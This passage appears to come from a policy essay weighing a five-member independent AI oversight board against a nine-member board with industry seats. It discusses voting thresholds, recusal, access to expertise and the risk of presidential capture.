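If the legislature removed the four industry seats and let the five independents decide with three votes, they could fine OpenAI even with two members absent or opposed, and they could write the testing rule without unanimity. In the urgent case, they would have delayed Anthropic's model by 3 votes to 2, so the deadlock came from the industry votes and the higher threshold that came with them.

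The strongest argument for this smaller board is that the industry members of the larger one are least able to vote when their knowledge is most relevant. They must withdraw from industry-wide rules, and cross-holdings or rivalry keep most of them out of cases about particular companies. They may still vote on a competitor's or supplier's product, and between votes a seat could give them access to confidential papers about competitors. The five independents could get much of the same knowledge from a public advisory forum and their own technical staff.

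The best argument for industry seats is that members of such a forum can answer only the questions the board thinks to ask. An engineer who works on frontier models and attends every board meeting might notice that a developer could pass a proposed test without making its model any safer, which a former engineer with outdated knowledge might miss. Companies might also share more with a board on which they have a vote.

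Industry seats also make it harder for whoever appoints the independent members to control the board. A president with three loyal appointees would control the five-member board, but would need two more votes on the nine-member board when everyone votes. When the industry members withdraw from voting on an industry-wide rule, three votes are again enough, and these are the decisions a president might most want to control.

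The choice depends partly on whether the board can compel companies to cooperate. If membership is voluntary, as Hassabis proposed for the first stage of his plan, developers may refuse to share their models with a board on which they have no vote. A board with a legal right to inspect models, question engineers and read internal test results has much less need to offer developers a vote. The five-member version seems better for a board with those powers, provided it can pay enough to recruit its own engineers.
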